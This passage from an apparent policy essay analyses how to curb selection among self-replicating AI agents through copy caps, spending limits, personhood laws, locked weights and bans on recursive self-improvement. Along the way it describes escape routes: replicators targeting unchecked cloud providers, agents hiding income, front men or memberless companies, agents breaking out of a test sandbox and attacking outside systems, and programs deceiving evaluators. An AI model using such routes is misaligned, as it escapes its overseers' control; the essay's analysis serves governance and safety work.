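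A release would then depend on six conditions. The agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant must carry a revocable signature. Agents must run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and an independent party must log their riskier actions. The developer must set shutdown tests in advance and show that the agent still accepts shutdown in conditions unlike its training.

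Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but supply no numbers, such as how many of the five properties should trigger the conditions or how long a memory has to last before it counts. A fairly ordinary coding assistant may have all five: it starts sub-agents, keeps notes between sessions, writes small tools for itself, competes for users' approval and has a browser. A yes-or-no test would put it in the same class as a program that pays for its own servers. The most useful refinement would be to measure how much of the loop runs without a person, for instance by counting the generations that can pass before anyone has to approve something.

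### Three test cases

A cap is easiest to apply to a firm running 30,000 authorised agents, since the owner is known and wants to stay in business. Even then, requiring a human to approve every copy would be impractical, because 30,000 approvals at one minute each would take 500 hours. The firm would instead approve a batch, specifying the variant, the number of copies and an end date. If the register then showed 30,012 agents running, the extra twelve would be worth investigating.

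A numerical limit is harder to apply to this firm. One loaded copy of a model can serve many conversations at once, so 30,000 agents might run on 300 copies of the weights. The firm would then be far over a limit of 10,000 if the regulator counted agents, but well under it if the regulator counted copies of the weights. Batch approval also has a loophole, because a manager could approve 30,000 places each month and let software decide which variants fill them. Every copy would be authorised, but a person would no longer choose among the variants, which would move the firm some way from a breeder setting towards an ecosystem setting.

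When an open-weight model runs on a home computer, there is no provider to ask for identification or close an account. The owner may legitimately copy the model from one machine to another. The EU Code's register covers only unreleased weights, so the last good opportunity for a cap is the test before release. Even a model that passes can change afterwards. The European Commission lists vulnerability to the removal of safeguards among the sources of risk that signatories should consider, and users with open weights have everything they need to attempt it. A cap could still work when the model tries to rent a server or use a service that requires a signature, but enforcing one inside the home would mean monitoring private devices.

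The most damaging gap in a cap on replication is a cloud provider in a state that doesn't take part. Suppose each copy of a replicator would leave three others if unchecked, and nine-tenths of the world's rentable servers belong to providers whose checks never fail, while the rest have no checks. A replicator that tried servers at random would have an R (the average number of new copies each copy leaves) of 0.3 and die out. One that went straight to the unchecked tenth would have an R of 3 until those servers filled up. Any lineage that inherits the address of an unchecked provider therefore escapes almost the whole effect of 90% coverage.

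IDAIS proposed to deal with such states through trade. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met the common standard. This gives a state that exports AI products a strong reason to comply, but it gives less reason to one that only rents out machines and has customers who pay in advance. Participating countries could also block payments to the provider or refuse its network traffic. This would make it harder for the copies there to earn money or spread, though it would not shut them down.

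### The burden on ordinary software

Cloud programs routinely copy themselves. When a shop's website gets busy, its software starts extra copies of the web server, then removes them when traffic falls. Other systems automatically replace copies that fail. A law against software that starts copies of itself without human approval would forbid these practices, and checking every new instance against a register would add delay and cost to programs that nobody is worried about.

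Letting one approval cover many copies would answer part of the objection. Website owners commonly set a maximum number of server copies in advance and pay for them, so a human has already authorised every copy up to that maximum. The rule could also apply only to AI agents that can obtain computing power or credentials for themselves, which a web server normally can't.

Current laws limit the burden by covering few companies. Shumaker notes that the duties in Illinois fall on a small number of very large developers and not on ordinary business users, though the firm expects them to affect suppliers' contracts and how customers plan for incidents. But the replicators that did best on modest hardware in 2026 were small open-weight models, and most people who modify and run them are not large developers. Customer identification would reach more of those people, but every cloud provider would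 have to ask every customer for identity documents. A compromise would be to ask only customers who rent enough computing power to run a capable model, though that amount falls as small models improve.

### Compliance and enforcement

In the first six months of the Global Call for red lines, its organisers talked to diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops. Their account of progress lists no agreement among states on replication, and their deadline is the end of 2026.

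Under the EU Code, most evidence of compliance goes to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It receives the incident reports and can request records of tests and safeguards. The public may get summaries, from which companies can remove sensitive material. The list of where the weights are stored is internal, so outsiders can't compare it with the copies that exist.

Unlike the California and New York laws, Illinois's will require independent audits of large developers, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audits start only in 2028. Developers will have 30 days after receiving an audit report to publish a redacted copy, according to Skadden. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law. If a rogue copy took over someone's computer, that person could report it but couldn't sue the developer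 under any of these acts.

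## Limits on spending, ownership and resources

An AI system that copies itself onto rented servers has to pay for them, so limiting its money can stop it without anyone having to find its copies. Money also affects selection, because an agent that keeps its earnings can spend them on making more copies of itself.

Suppose an agent that designs posters earns $300 a month and costs $200 a month to run, and that setting up a copy costs $500. If the agent saves its $100 monthly surplus, it can afford a copy after five months. If every copy does the same, there are four agents after ten months, 64 after 30 months and 4,096 after five years. A more careful variant that spends $30 a month checking that its work is legal can afford a copy only about every seven months. After five years there are 256 agents of this variant, a sixteenth as many, because of an alignment cost equal to a tenth of revenue.

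Suppose a rule sends each month's surplus to the agent's owner. Neither variant can then pay for a copy, so the careful one no longer falls behind. The total number of agents may still grow just as fast, because an owner who spends $500 on another agent gets the money back in five months. But a person now decides whether to buy another agent and which variant to buy, which moves the lineage back towards a breeder setting. The owner still has a reason to choose the hasty variant, which earns $100 a month rather than $70, unless fines for illegal work make up the difference.

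The rule also favors agents that hide income. An agent that reports $250 of income and hides another $50 can buy a copy of itself every ten months, while honest agents make none. Customers should therefore pay the owner directly, so that the agent never holds the money.

A weaker rule, which limits how much an agent may keep each month, can work if agents don't last long. An agent that runs for two years and keeps $100 a month saves $2,400, enough to leave four copies of itself. If it may keep only $20 a month, it saves $480 and can't pay for even one. But if the price of a copy falls to $240, the same allowance pays for two, and the population grows. The allowance therefore has to fall as computing gets cheaper.

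### Spending, holding, owning and acquiring

An agent that buys a train ticket with its user's card is spending the user's money on the user's behalf, and any money it doesn't spend still belongs to the user.

Holding assets means having practical control of them. An agent that has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the coins whether or not any court thinks they belong to it. Legally owning assets means that a court would enforce the agent's claim to them against other people. One party can hold assets that another owns, as when a trustee holds a child's money.

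An AI agent needs computing power to run copies of itself. Money helps it multiply only if it can buy or rent computers, and an agent that steals them can multiply without money. Cloud providers can restrict access to computing power by verifying their customers' identities.

Selection depends on the assets an agent controls and the computing power it can get. Legal ownership matters less, because a program that controls a wallet can pay its server bill without being a legal person. But most legislation concerns ownership, and most payment systems limit only spending.

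### How agents pay

Companies have built several ways to limit spending by AI agents. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created and donated in spring 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for security standards. In AP2, a user authorises payments through signed digital documents called mandates. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a mandate starts "open", containing the user's conditions, and "closes" when it authorises a specific amount for a specific purchase.

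The user doesn't have to be present when the agent completes a purchase. Google's example is an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale. According to the payments company Eco, an open payment mandate can restrict the budget, the payees, the means of payment, the size and date of each payment, and how often the agent may repeat a payment. It also contains the agent's public key, which ties the permission to that agent.

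These restrictions were designed for shopping, but they could also hinder replication. If a user allows an agent to pay only ticket sellers, the agent can't rent a server with that money. A copy that inherited the agent's secret key might use the same mandate, but the two together couldn't exceed the original budget as long as someone tracks their combined spending.

The card networks have similar schemes. Mastercard developed one called Verifiable Intent with Google, and the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that Visa has connected its agent payments to ChatGPT. Use of AP2 was still at the pilot stage in July 2026, when Lumar (2026), a website analysis company, found no verified case of an outside company using it in everyday business.

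Cryptocurrency wallets are easier for software to use. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes wallets that limit spending per session and the size of each transaction. They use x402, a protocol that lets programs pay each other without a human. Coinbase counts more than 50 million x402 transactions, but it is unclear from that figure how many agents were paying or whose money they used. The Defiant's *Coinbase Gives AI Agents Their Own Accounts to Trade and Pay* describes a separate Coinbase account for agents, with a spending limit set by the user. The internet company Cloudflare has announced wallets that let the account owner cap what each agent can spend.

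A per-session cap does little to prevent replication, since an agent limited to $50 a session can spend $500 in ten sessions unless its user also limits the number of sessions. More importantly, all these limits protect the owner's money from the agent, and the owner can choose not to set them. They don't apply to money that an agent earns and keeps in another wallet, which is the money that matters in the poster example.

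### Agents built to fund themselves

Some developers want to build the kind of agent that such limits would prevent. Sigil Wen's *Automaton* is an open-source program for an agent that pays for its own computing, improves itself and replicates. According to its documentation, an agent that cannot pay "stops existing", which creates selection pressure.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands of these agents were already running, and that some used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed for revenue. No independent source has confirmed this. If true, it would show that agents can spend quickly, but not that they make a profit. An agent funded by its founder's credit has an R of zero once the credit runs out, unless it has earned enough by then to pay for copies.

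Wen presents the project as a safety measure, arguing that it is better to build autonomous AI in the open than in secret. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* instead links the project to gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence step by step as AI systems take over what people used to do.

Researchers at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley describe the same loop in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), in which an agent earns money online, pays its running costs, copies itself to other cloud providers and adjusts its strategy. Their diagram shows the agent receiving $5 for work such as a poster and paying out 75 cents. An agent with those margins would multiply quickly, but the figures are illustrative and were not measured in a working business.

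Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese project that comes closest to a survival test. The researchers gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five failed, and one was still supporting itself after five months. The work has not been peer reviewed, and one survivor in six could be due to luck. Surviving is also easier than replicating, since a survivor only has to cover its own costs. If the result holds up, though, selection could act on it, because anyone starting another six agents would begin with the survivor.

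### Laws on personhood and property

A legal person is anything that can have rights and duties in law, such as a human being, a company or a city. Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from being legal persons.

| State | What the law or bill provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | In force since 2022 |
| North Dakota | The word "person" in state law excludes AI | In force since 2023 |
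| Utah | Public bodies may not grant or recognise legal personhood in AI | In force since May 2024; under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines | Enacted April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | AI systems are not persons and cannot hold legal rights | Passed the House in 2026, stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | AI may not own or control property or manage a company | In committee, with three hearings by November 2025 |

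The wording of these laws affects how strong they are. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) binds courts, the legislature and other bodies that make rules or decide cases. It defines legal personhood to include the rights of companies as well as those of individuals, so a Utah court couldn't treat an AI as the owner of a bank account by comparing it to a company. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* is weaker. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out that it only defines a word for reading other statutes, and that legislators removed an outright prohibition from the original bill. Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) tracks, also relies on a definition.

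The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, sued to overturn Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article counts at least nine states with such laws or bills and objects that none of them expires or requires a review as the science changes. It also reports that legislators have a practical reason for these measures, which is to keep companies from blaming their software for accidents. The sponsor in Oklahoma gave this reason for his bill, which HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) lists among the many that stalled in the state's Senate.

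Only Ohio's bill is mainly about what matters for selection. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent AI systems from "owning, controlling, or holding title to" any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Everything an AI system earns would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. This is close to the rule in the poster example that sends the surplus to the owner, but it has two gaps. First, the developer, deployer and operator may be three different people, and the bill doesn't rank their claims. Second, a legal right to the coins in a wallet doesn't give the owner access to them if only the agent has the key. The bill has made little visible progress. Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists its last hearing as November 13, 2025, when the technology industry group TechNet testified against it.

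### Companies without members

An AI system might not need to be a legal person if it could control one. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern described how one might do so through a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American business whose owners are called members.

A program can control assets without being recognised as a person if a company legally owns them. To arrange this, a founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement (the company's internal rulebook) that requires the company to do whatever the program determines, transfers money to the company, and then resigns. The company now has no members, but it can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program controls what it does.

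Under a uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can change this default, and that two companies could in any case own each other. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept a company without members. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought Bayern's method would work and saw it as a danger. He expected it to be hard to ban because states compete for company registration fees.

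The personhood laws leave most of this route open. Liebman notes that Idaho and Utah exclude AI but keep personhood for corporations, and Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) expressly protects companies that the state recognised before July 2022. Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" that AI operates, and favours repealing it. By contrast, Ohio's bill would void any appointment of an AI as officer, director, manager "or similar role". A court would have to decide whether a rulebook that obliges a company to follow software creates such a role. A founder could also register the company in a more permissive state. One such state may be enough to get around the limits, as may one unchecked cloud provider.

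An agent can benefit from Bayern's method even if he is wrong about the law. If a court takes two years to dissolve the company, the poster agent will have had time to pay for four copies of itself.

### The case for giving AI systems rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in five steps that denying AI systems property makes people less safe.

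1. Some future AI systems will have goals that differ from people's and will be able to act strategically to achieve them.
2. Under present law, such a system can't own anything or enforce a promise, so it has little to gain from peace with humans.
3. Each side therefore does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would lose heavily in the conflict.
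4. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage would let the two sides trade, in small transactions that they repeat many times.
5. Each side would then lose its future gains from trade if it attacked, so both would have a reason to keep the peace.

The third step describes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves it with 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by staying peaceful.

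Repeated trade can make peace more profitable than attack. If peace brings 3 in every round and another round follows with probability *d*, the expected total from peace is 3/(1 − *d*). If an attack brings 4 once and ends all trade, peace is better whenever *d* is above 1/4. Salib and Goldstein expect that a right not to suffer needless harm, such as the law gives some animals, would do little to discourage an AI from attacking, because it would protect the AI without giving it a growing income that it would lose by fighting.

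The argument for peace depends on how much an attacker could win. If taking over the world is worth 100 instead of 4, peace is better only if the chance of another round is above 97%. The argument is most persuasive for AI systems that could do serious damage but would probably not win outright, and less so for one that could safely take everything.

### Whether the argument survives competition among lineages

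Salib and Goldstein's main model has two sides, humans and AI systems, whereas a population of competing lineages has many, with different prospects. An agent with one month's rent left and no customers has almost no chance of trading again, so the threat of losing future trade hardly affects it. If agents that can't pay their rent stop existing, some will be in this position every month.

Rights could still make competition less violent. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a "social contract" with AI systems, argues that the contract would benefit agents by protecting them from each other as well as from humans. If courts reliably penalized theft, lineages that stole would grow more slowly than lineages that worked, so selection would favor a trait people want.

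But it would not stop law-abiding lineages from displacing people or each other. Suppose two versions of the poster agent never break a contract, but one puts its whole surplus into copies and the other gives half to human charities. The first version doubles in number every five months and the second every ten. If each starts as a single agent, after five years there are 4,096 of the first and 64 of the second. Without limits on copying, property rights would speed up the process that a spending limit is supposed to slow, because they protect the savings that make this growth possible.

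Growth could also weaken the reason for peace between AI systems and people. While AI systems need people as customers and can't survive without them to repair their hardware, a war would harm both sides. If thousands of agents traded mostly with each other and did their own repairs, losing human customers would harm them much less.

Copying also weakens the right to sue. Suppose an agent makes $500 by cheating a customer, spends it on a copy of itself and goes bankrupt. If the copy is a separate legal person, the customer may get nothing back while the lineage continues. Courts could prevent this by making all members of a lineage liable for each other's debts, which would also give each copy a reason to watch the others. *Against Coercion* proposes giving each agent inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist, but leaves open how to count agents that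 can be copied. Under this rule, every unauthorised copy that counted as an agent would gain a right to the server it was running on.

Other supporters of AI rights accept more limits. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that rights would outlaw shutdown by proposing to weigh AI rights against human rights through due process, as courts do when people's rights conflict. A fast replicator would keep spreading during the hearings, so authorities would have to switch it off first and hear the case afterwards. That might be fair because, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), an AI system, unlike a person, can go offline for a while without permanent harm.

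Salib and Goldstein's case therefore still holds as an argument about avoiding war, but it is not a remedy for selection. One could pursue both aims by letting an agent own money and enforce contracts while requiring a human's approval before it buys computing power for a copy. Such an agent would have something to lose in a war but could not multiply on its own. This compromise would appeal less to an AI system whose goals require many copies, and selection tends to produce such systems.

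### What the limits cost

Agents that can't hold accounts can pay people to hold accounts for them. Suppose someone lends the poster agent his name and bank account for $40 a month. The agent's monthly surplus falls from $100 to $60, so it can afford a copy about every eight months instead of every five. The limit slows the agent's growth without stopping it, and now favours agents that are good at recruiting helpers.

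The front man gives the authorities someone to find. Under Ohio's bill, the money would probably be legally his if he operated the agent, so he could keep it all and the agent couldn't sue him. He might also be liable for damage the agent caused. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California rule, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Such rules make honest people less willing to lend their names, but they have little effect on someone who has a false identity or nothing to lose.

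Limits also prevent useful business. An agent that may spend freely can try dozens of paid services and choose the best, which is what Cloudflare designed its wallets for. A translation agent that can rent a second server on a busy day serves its customers faster. If a rule takes an agent's whole surplus every month, the agent has no reserve, and one unexpectedly high server bill shuts it down.

A regulator could allow a reserve smaller than the price of a copy. If a copy costs $500, for example, a $400 reserve would keep the agent running for two months without income. But one agent could lend another enough to buy a copy, so the rule would also have to cover loans and gifts between agents. A simpler rule would allow a larger reserve and restrict what the agent can buy. An agent with a list of approved payees could pay its suppliers and its existing server bill, but would need its owner's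 consent for a new server. This would interfere much less with ordinary trade, though it wouldn't restrain agents whose owners would approve any profitable purchase.

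## Restricting variation through locked goals and limits on self-modification

Limits on copying and spending hold down the number of AI systems. Another remedy is to keep the copies identical, however many there are. If every copy of an office assistant performs its safety check, no copy can win customers by skipping it, so selection has no differences to act on.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, quantifies this with a version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If offspring never differ from their parents, a population's average growth factor rises in each generation by the variance of the growth factors divided by their average. The two variants of the office assistant multiply by 1.1 and 1.2 a month. An even mixture averages 1.15, and that average rises by about 0.002 the next month. A population of only cautious copies has no variance,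 so its average stays at 1.1.

A lock can also come too late. If ten of 1,000 copies already skip the check, a ban on further changes protects those ten as well, and they take over as fast as they would have without it. A developer has to remove unwanted variants before locking the rest.

### How exact copying has to be

Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of differing from its parent. The chance that a single line of descent is still unchanged after 1,000 generations is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

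| Chance of a change per copy | Lines unchanged after 1,000 generations | Changed copies per million made |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 1 |

The last column matters more, because selection can start from a single variant that spreads faster. Most random changes to a program break it or do nothing. But if one change in a thousand helped a copy spread, an error rate of 0.1% would still produce one such variant per million copies.

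Computers can achieve far lower copying error rates than any in the table. A program can compare each new file's fingerprint with the original's and discard any file that doesn't match, which catches practically all accidental damage. Variation among AI systems therefore comes almost entirely from people changing them and from agents editing themselves or learning.

### Restricting each source of variation

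An agent that can edit its own instructions, tools or control code can become a new variant in minutes. The simplest restriction is to make those files read-only for the agent and have a separate process install changes that a person has approved. This slows improvement, because the agent can try fewer variants of itself. In the most favourable case that Lo and Zhao consider, the gain from trying more variants grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, so cutting the number from 100 to ten halves the gain. On harder problems the gain is smaller and has a ceiling. A developer could keep part of the benefit by allowing only as many variants as a person has time to examine.

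An agent that learns while it works becomes a different variant even if nobody edits it. Wiping its memory after every task would prevent this, but the agent would forget its customers' preferences and repeat its mistakes. A milder rule lets each agent learn but starts every new copy from the same approved snapshot, so new copies don't inherit what earlier ones learned and have to learn the job again.

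Agents can also store what they learn outside their own memory. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes an incident in which more than 1,200 agents broke out of a developer's test environment and coordinated on a makeshift message board. Wiping each agent's memory would have left the board intact, so a rule on memory has to cover every place where agents can leave notes for one another.

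Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. A developer can prevent this by keeping the weights private, offering fine-tuning as a service, and checking the training data and the resulting model. Users would lose much of the appeal of open models, such as being able to adapt a model on their own machine without showing anyone their data.

Researchers have looked for a compromise in open models that resist harmful fine-tuning. One approach simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until further training on harmful material has little effect. Another removes dangerous material from the original training data, so that an attacker has to add new knowledge instead of restoring knowledge the model already contains. Both make attacks harder but not impossible. Some defences that withstood their designers' attacks failed when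 other researchers changed the training settings, and a user can supply the missing information in a prompt.

Research on fine-tuning resistance mostly aims to block particular abilities, such as help with weapons. A model can be trained to skip a slow safety check or flatter its users without gaining any of these abilities, and that training looks like ordinary customisation. Fine-tuning resistance would therefore do little to stop many of the variants that competition favours.

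Successors are even harder to restrict, because their makers want them to be different. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain points out that people may ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". The selection criterion would then change along with the systems, and after a few generations the systems could have little in common with their ancestors.

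A developer could forbid its AI systems from working on their successors, but if it did so alone, it would fall behind its rivals. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved in one year by as much as earlier models had in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, a company that gave up AI assistance would make about 1.2 years' worth of progress in a year, while a rival that kept using it would make two. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

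### Verifying weights and verifying goals

Signed fingerprints, which a cloud provider could use to enforce a cap, can also prove that a model's weights are exactly those its developer approved. A server that checks the fingerprint before loading the model can refuse a file in which even one number has changed. The technique is old and takes little computation, and it is reliable as long as servers perform the check and nobody steals the signing key.

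But if training has given a model a hidden aim, the file still passes the check. An inspector cannot look up the aim in the file either, because whatever makes the model pursue it is spread across numbers that also encode other things, such as grammar and geography.

Researchers can look for a model's goals by watching how it behaves in tests or by studying patterns of activity inside it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This was progress, but to trust a lock on a model's goals, developers would need to show that the model has no other hidden goals, which is harder than finding one planted goal.

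Developers admit they haven't solved this problem. National Law Review reports that one leading laboratory has warned that misalignment could compound with each new generation. Another says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

In practice, a developer can lock a model's weights, along with whatever goals they contain, but can't verify that those goals are the intended ones. Locking the weights may be enough to keep goals constant across exact copies running under the same instructions. It can't keep them constant in a successor, which has different weights and needs a new signature. Before signing, someone has to judge whether the successor still has the same goals.

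### Trusting an equally strong successor

The judge might be the AI system that builds the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe for its goal. The agent tries to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, but it runs into a logical problem.

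1. The successor will take any useful action that it can prove safe.
2. The agent can't check all those proofs in advance, because the successor will face situations that the agent hasn't foreseen. It has to show in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
3. Since both use the same axioms, the agent has to prove from its axioms that whatever those axioms prove about safety is true.
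4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks this step. If a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. An agent that could prove this about every claim of safety could therefore prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

The agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But that successor can trust only one with even weaker axioms, so each generation loses reasoning power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they considered the puzzle only partly solved. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has probabilities instead of proofs.

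Current AI models that help build their successors rely on tests rather than proofs, as human developers do, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them. The theorem rules out only the most straightforward guarantee that goals will stay fixed as a lineage improves. Requiring such a guarantee would also mean sacrificing a lot of performance for alignment.

### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris, who works at University College London's Institute of Neurology, asks what happens if AI systems design their successors and people control only which designs get to run. In his model, each program is a point on an endlessly branching tree. Program *m* proposes program *n* as its successor with probability *Q*ₙₘ, which people can't control. They do control fitness, *f*, the amount of computing power they give to each program's descendants. If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*,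 then

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

The branches never rejoin, so evolution never returns to an earlier design. Harris considers this reasonable because so many possible programs fit into one terabyte (a number with about 2.4 trillion digits) that a lineage would almost never arrive at the same one twice.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this set-up. A program might design a worse successor, which then designs an even worse one, until fitness approaches zero. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows, where that limit exists. It equals the geometric mean, across generations, of the lineage's average fitness.

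For example, a program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1.1 has a lineage exponent of 1.1. A program with a fitness of 1 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1.2 has an exponent of 1.2. The first lineage is larger for 13 generations, but the second overtakes it in the 14th and eventually makes up nearly the whole population. Selection thus favours programs that design good designers, and a test of a program's own performance can miss this ability. Harris also proves that a descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces.

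Harris adds a condition called η-locking to guarantee high fitness. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness converges to the highest value that the tree allows, and almost the whole population ends up close to that value.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, let η be 10% and the highest reachable fitness 2, and call a locked copy "elite" if its fitness is above 1.9. Elite copies produce only elite copies, so their number multiplies by more than 1.9 each generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply more slowly. An unlocked program may have a fitness as high as 2, but at least a tenth of its offspring are elite copies, so it has at most 1.8 other offspring. The elite copies therefore take over, and the same reasoning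 works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2.

Under a weaker rule, every program has a 10% chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This ensures only that the geometric mean of average fitness eventually stays at or above a tenth of the maximum, and fitness can keep fluctuating.

Locked copies in Harris's model make selection more effective, because they preserve each improvement while other programs keep varying. This is nearly the opposite of the remedy's purpose, which is to stop selection by banning variation. The copies preserve whatever design is fittest, which need not be good. If people allocate computing power by profit, the population converges on the most profitable design.

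Harris proves that a population's expected usefulness to people converges to the average usefulness of programs at the highest fitness, provided that average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits. The usefulness at the highest fitness may still be low. If a single badly misaligned program could do unlimited harm, convergence is not guaranteed, even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness.

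His result on deception treats a program's fitness as the sum of what it earns through real capability and what it earns by fooling human evaluators. Programs pass on the two traits independently. With η-locking and bounded fitness, selection drives both parts to their highest reachable values. If capability can earn up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 1, the population converges on a total of 11. Even a small reward for deception is enough, because deception carries no fitness penalty in the model. The result would change if evaluators caught deceivers often enough to make honest programs fitter.

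Harris provisionally advises keeping fitness bounded and basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. He expects this to reduce selection for deceiving human evaluators but not to eliminate reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score should measure.

The 1,200 agents with the message board show how serious reward hacking can be. They attacked outside systems to pass a test they expected to fail. In a related theoretical result, Lo and Zhao find that if an evaluation measures the wrong thing, an agent that tries more variants settles on the wrong behaviour faster, while its scores keep improving. Objective tests also measure skills better than motives. It is easy to test whether a program can sort a list, but much harder to test whether it would stay honest when it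 could gain by lying.

Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out communication between AI systems, alliances between lineages and the merging of code. Merging is already possible with open models, and a merged model has two parents, which a tree of descent doesn't allow. The theorems show what selection can do under simple conditions, but they don't predict how real AI systems will evolve.

### Bengio's proposed ban

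In September 2026, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News, he argued that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he compared the controls he thinks AI needs to those on nuclear arms.

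The ban would allow successors to vary but keep people in charge of each generation, so the lineage would be more like one controlled by a breeder. Developers might give up little at first. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system that developers have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

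Legislators who wanted to ban recursive self-improvement would have to define it. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) notes that some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun says that people have for years used older models to help build newer ones.

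Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak" recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from "strong" recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor on its own. The author supports laws that keep humans in control but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety research also depends on AI. This objection applies to bans broader than Bengio's, which covers only strong recursion.

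Still, a company could move from weak to strong recursion without an obvious break. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its model research and development under human supervision. If that share rose to 99% and a manager approved designs that nobody at the company understood, human supervision would be only nominal. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls for governments to set a common threshold for self-improvement and have it independently verified, because companies currently set and judge their own limits.

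Some critics on social media doubted that governments could enforce a ban, since they would have to monitor training systems and computing infrastructure around the world. Others feared that a ban would slow innovation. Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, had already argued in June against slowing self-improvement at all. He wanted as many people as possible to have access to it, to avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. That would spread power more widely, but it would also multiply the lineages that vary and compete.

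Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, urges Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately, before any law requires it, and to push for binding legislation that covers its competitors (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

### Locking in a mistake

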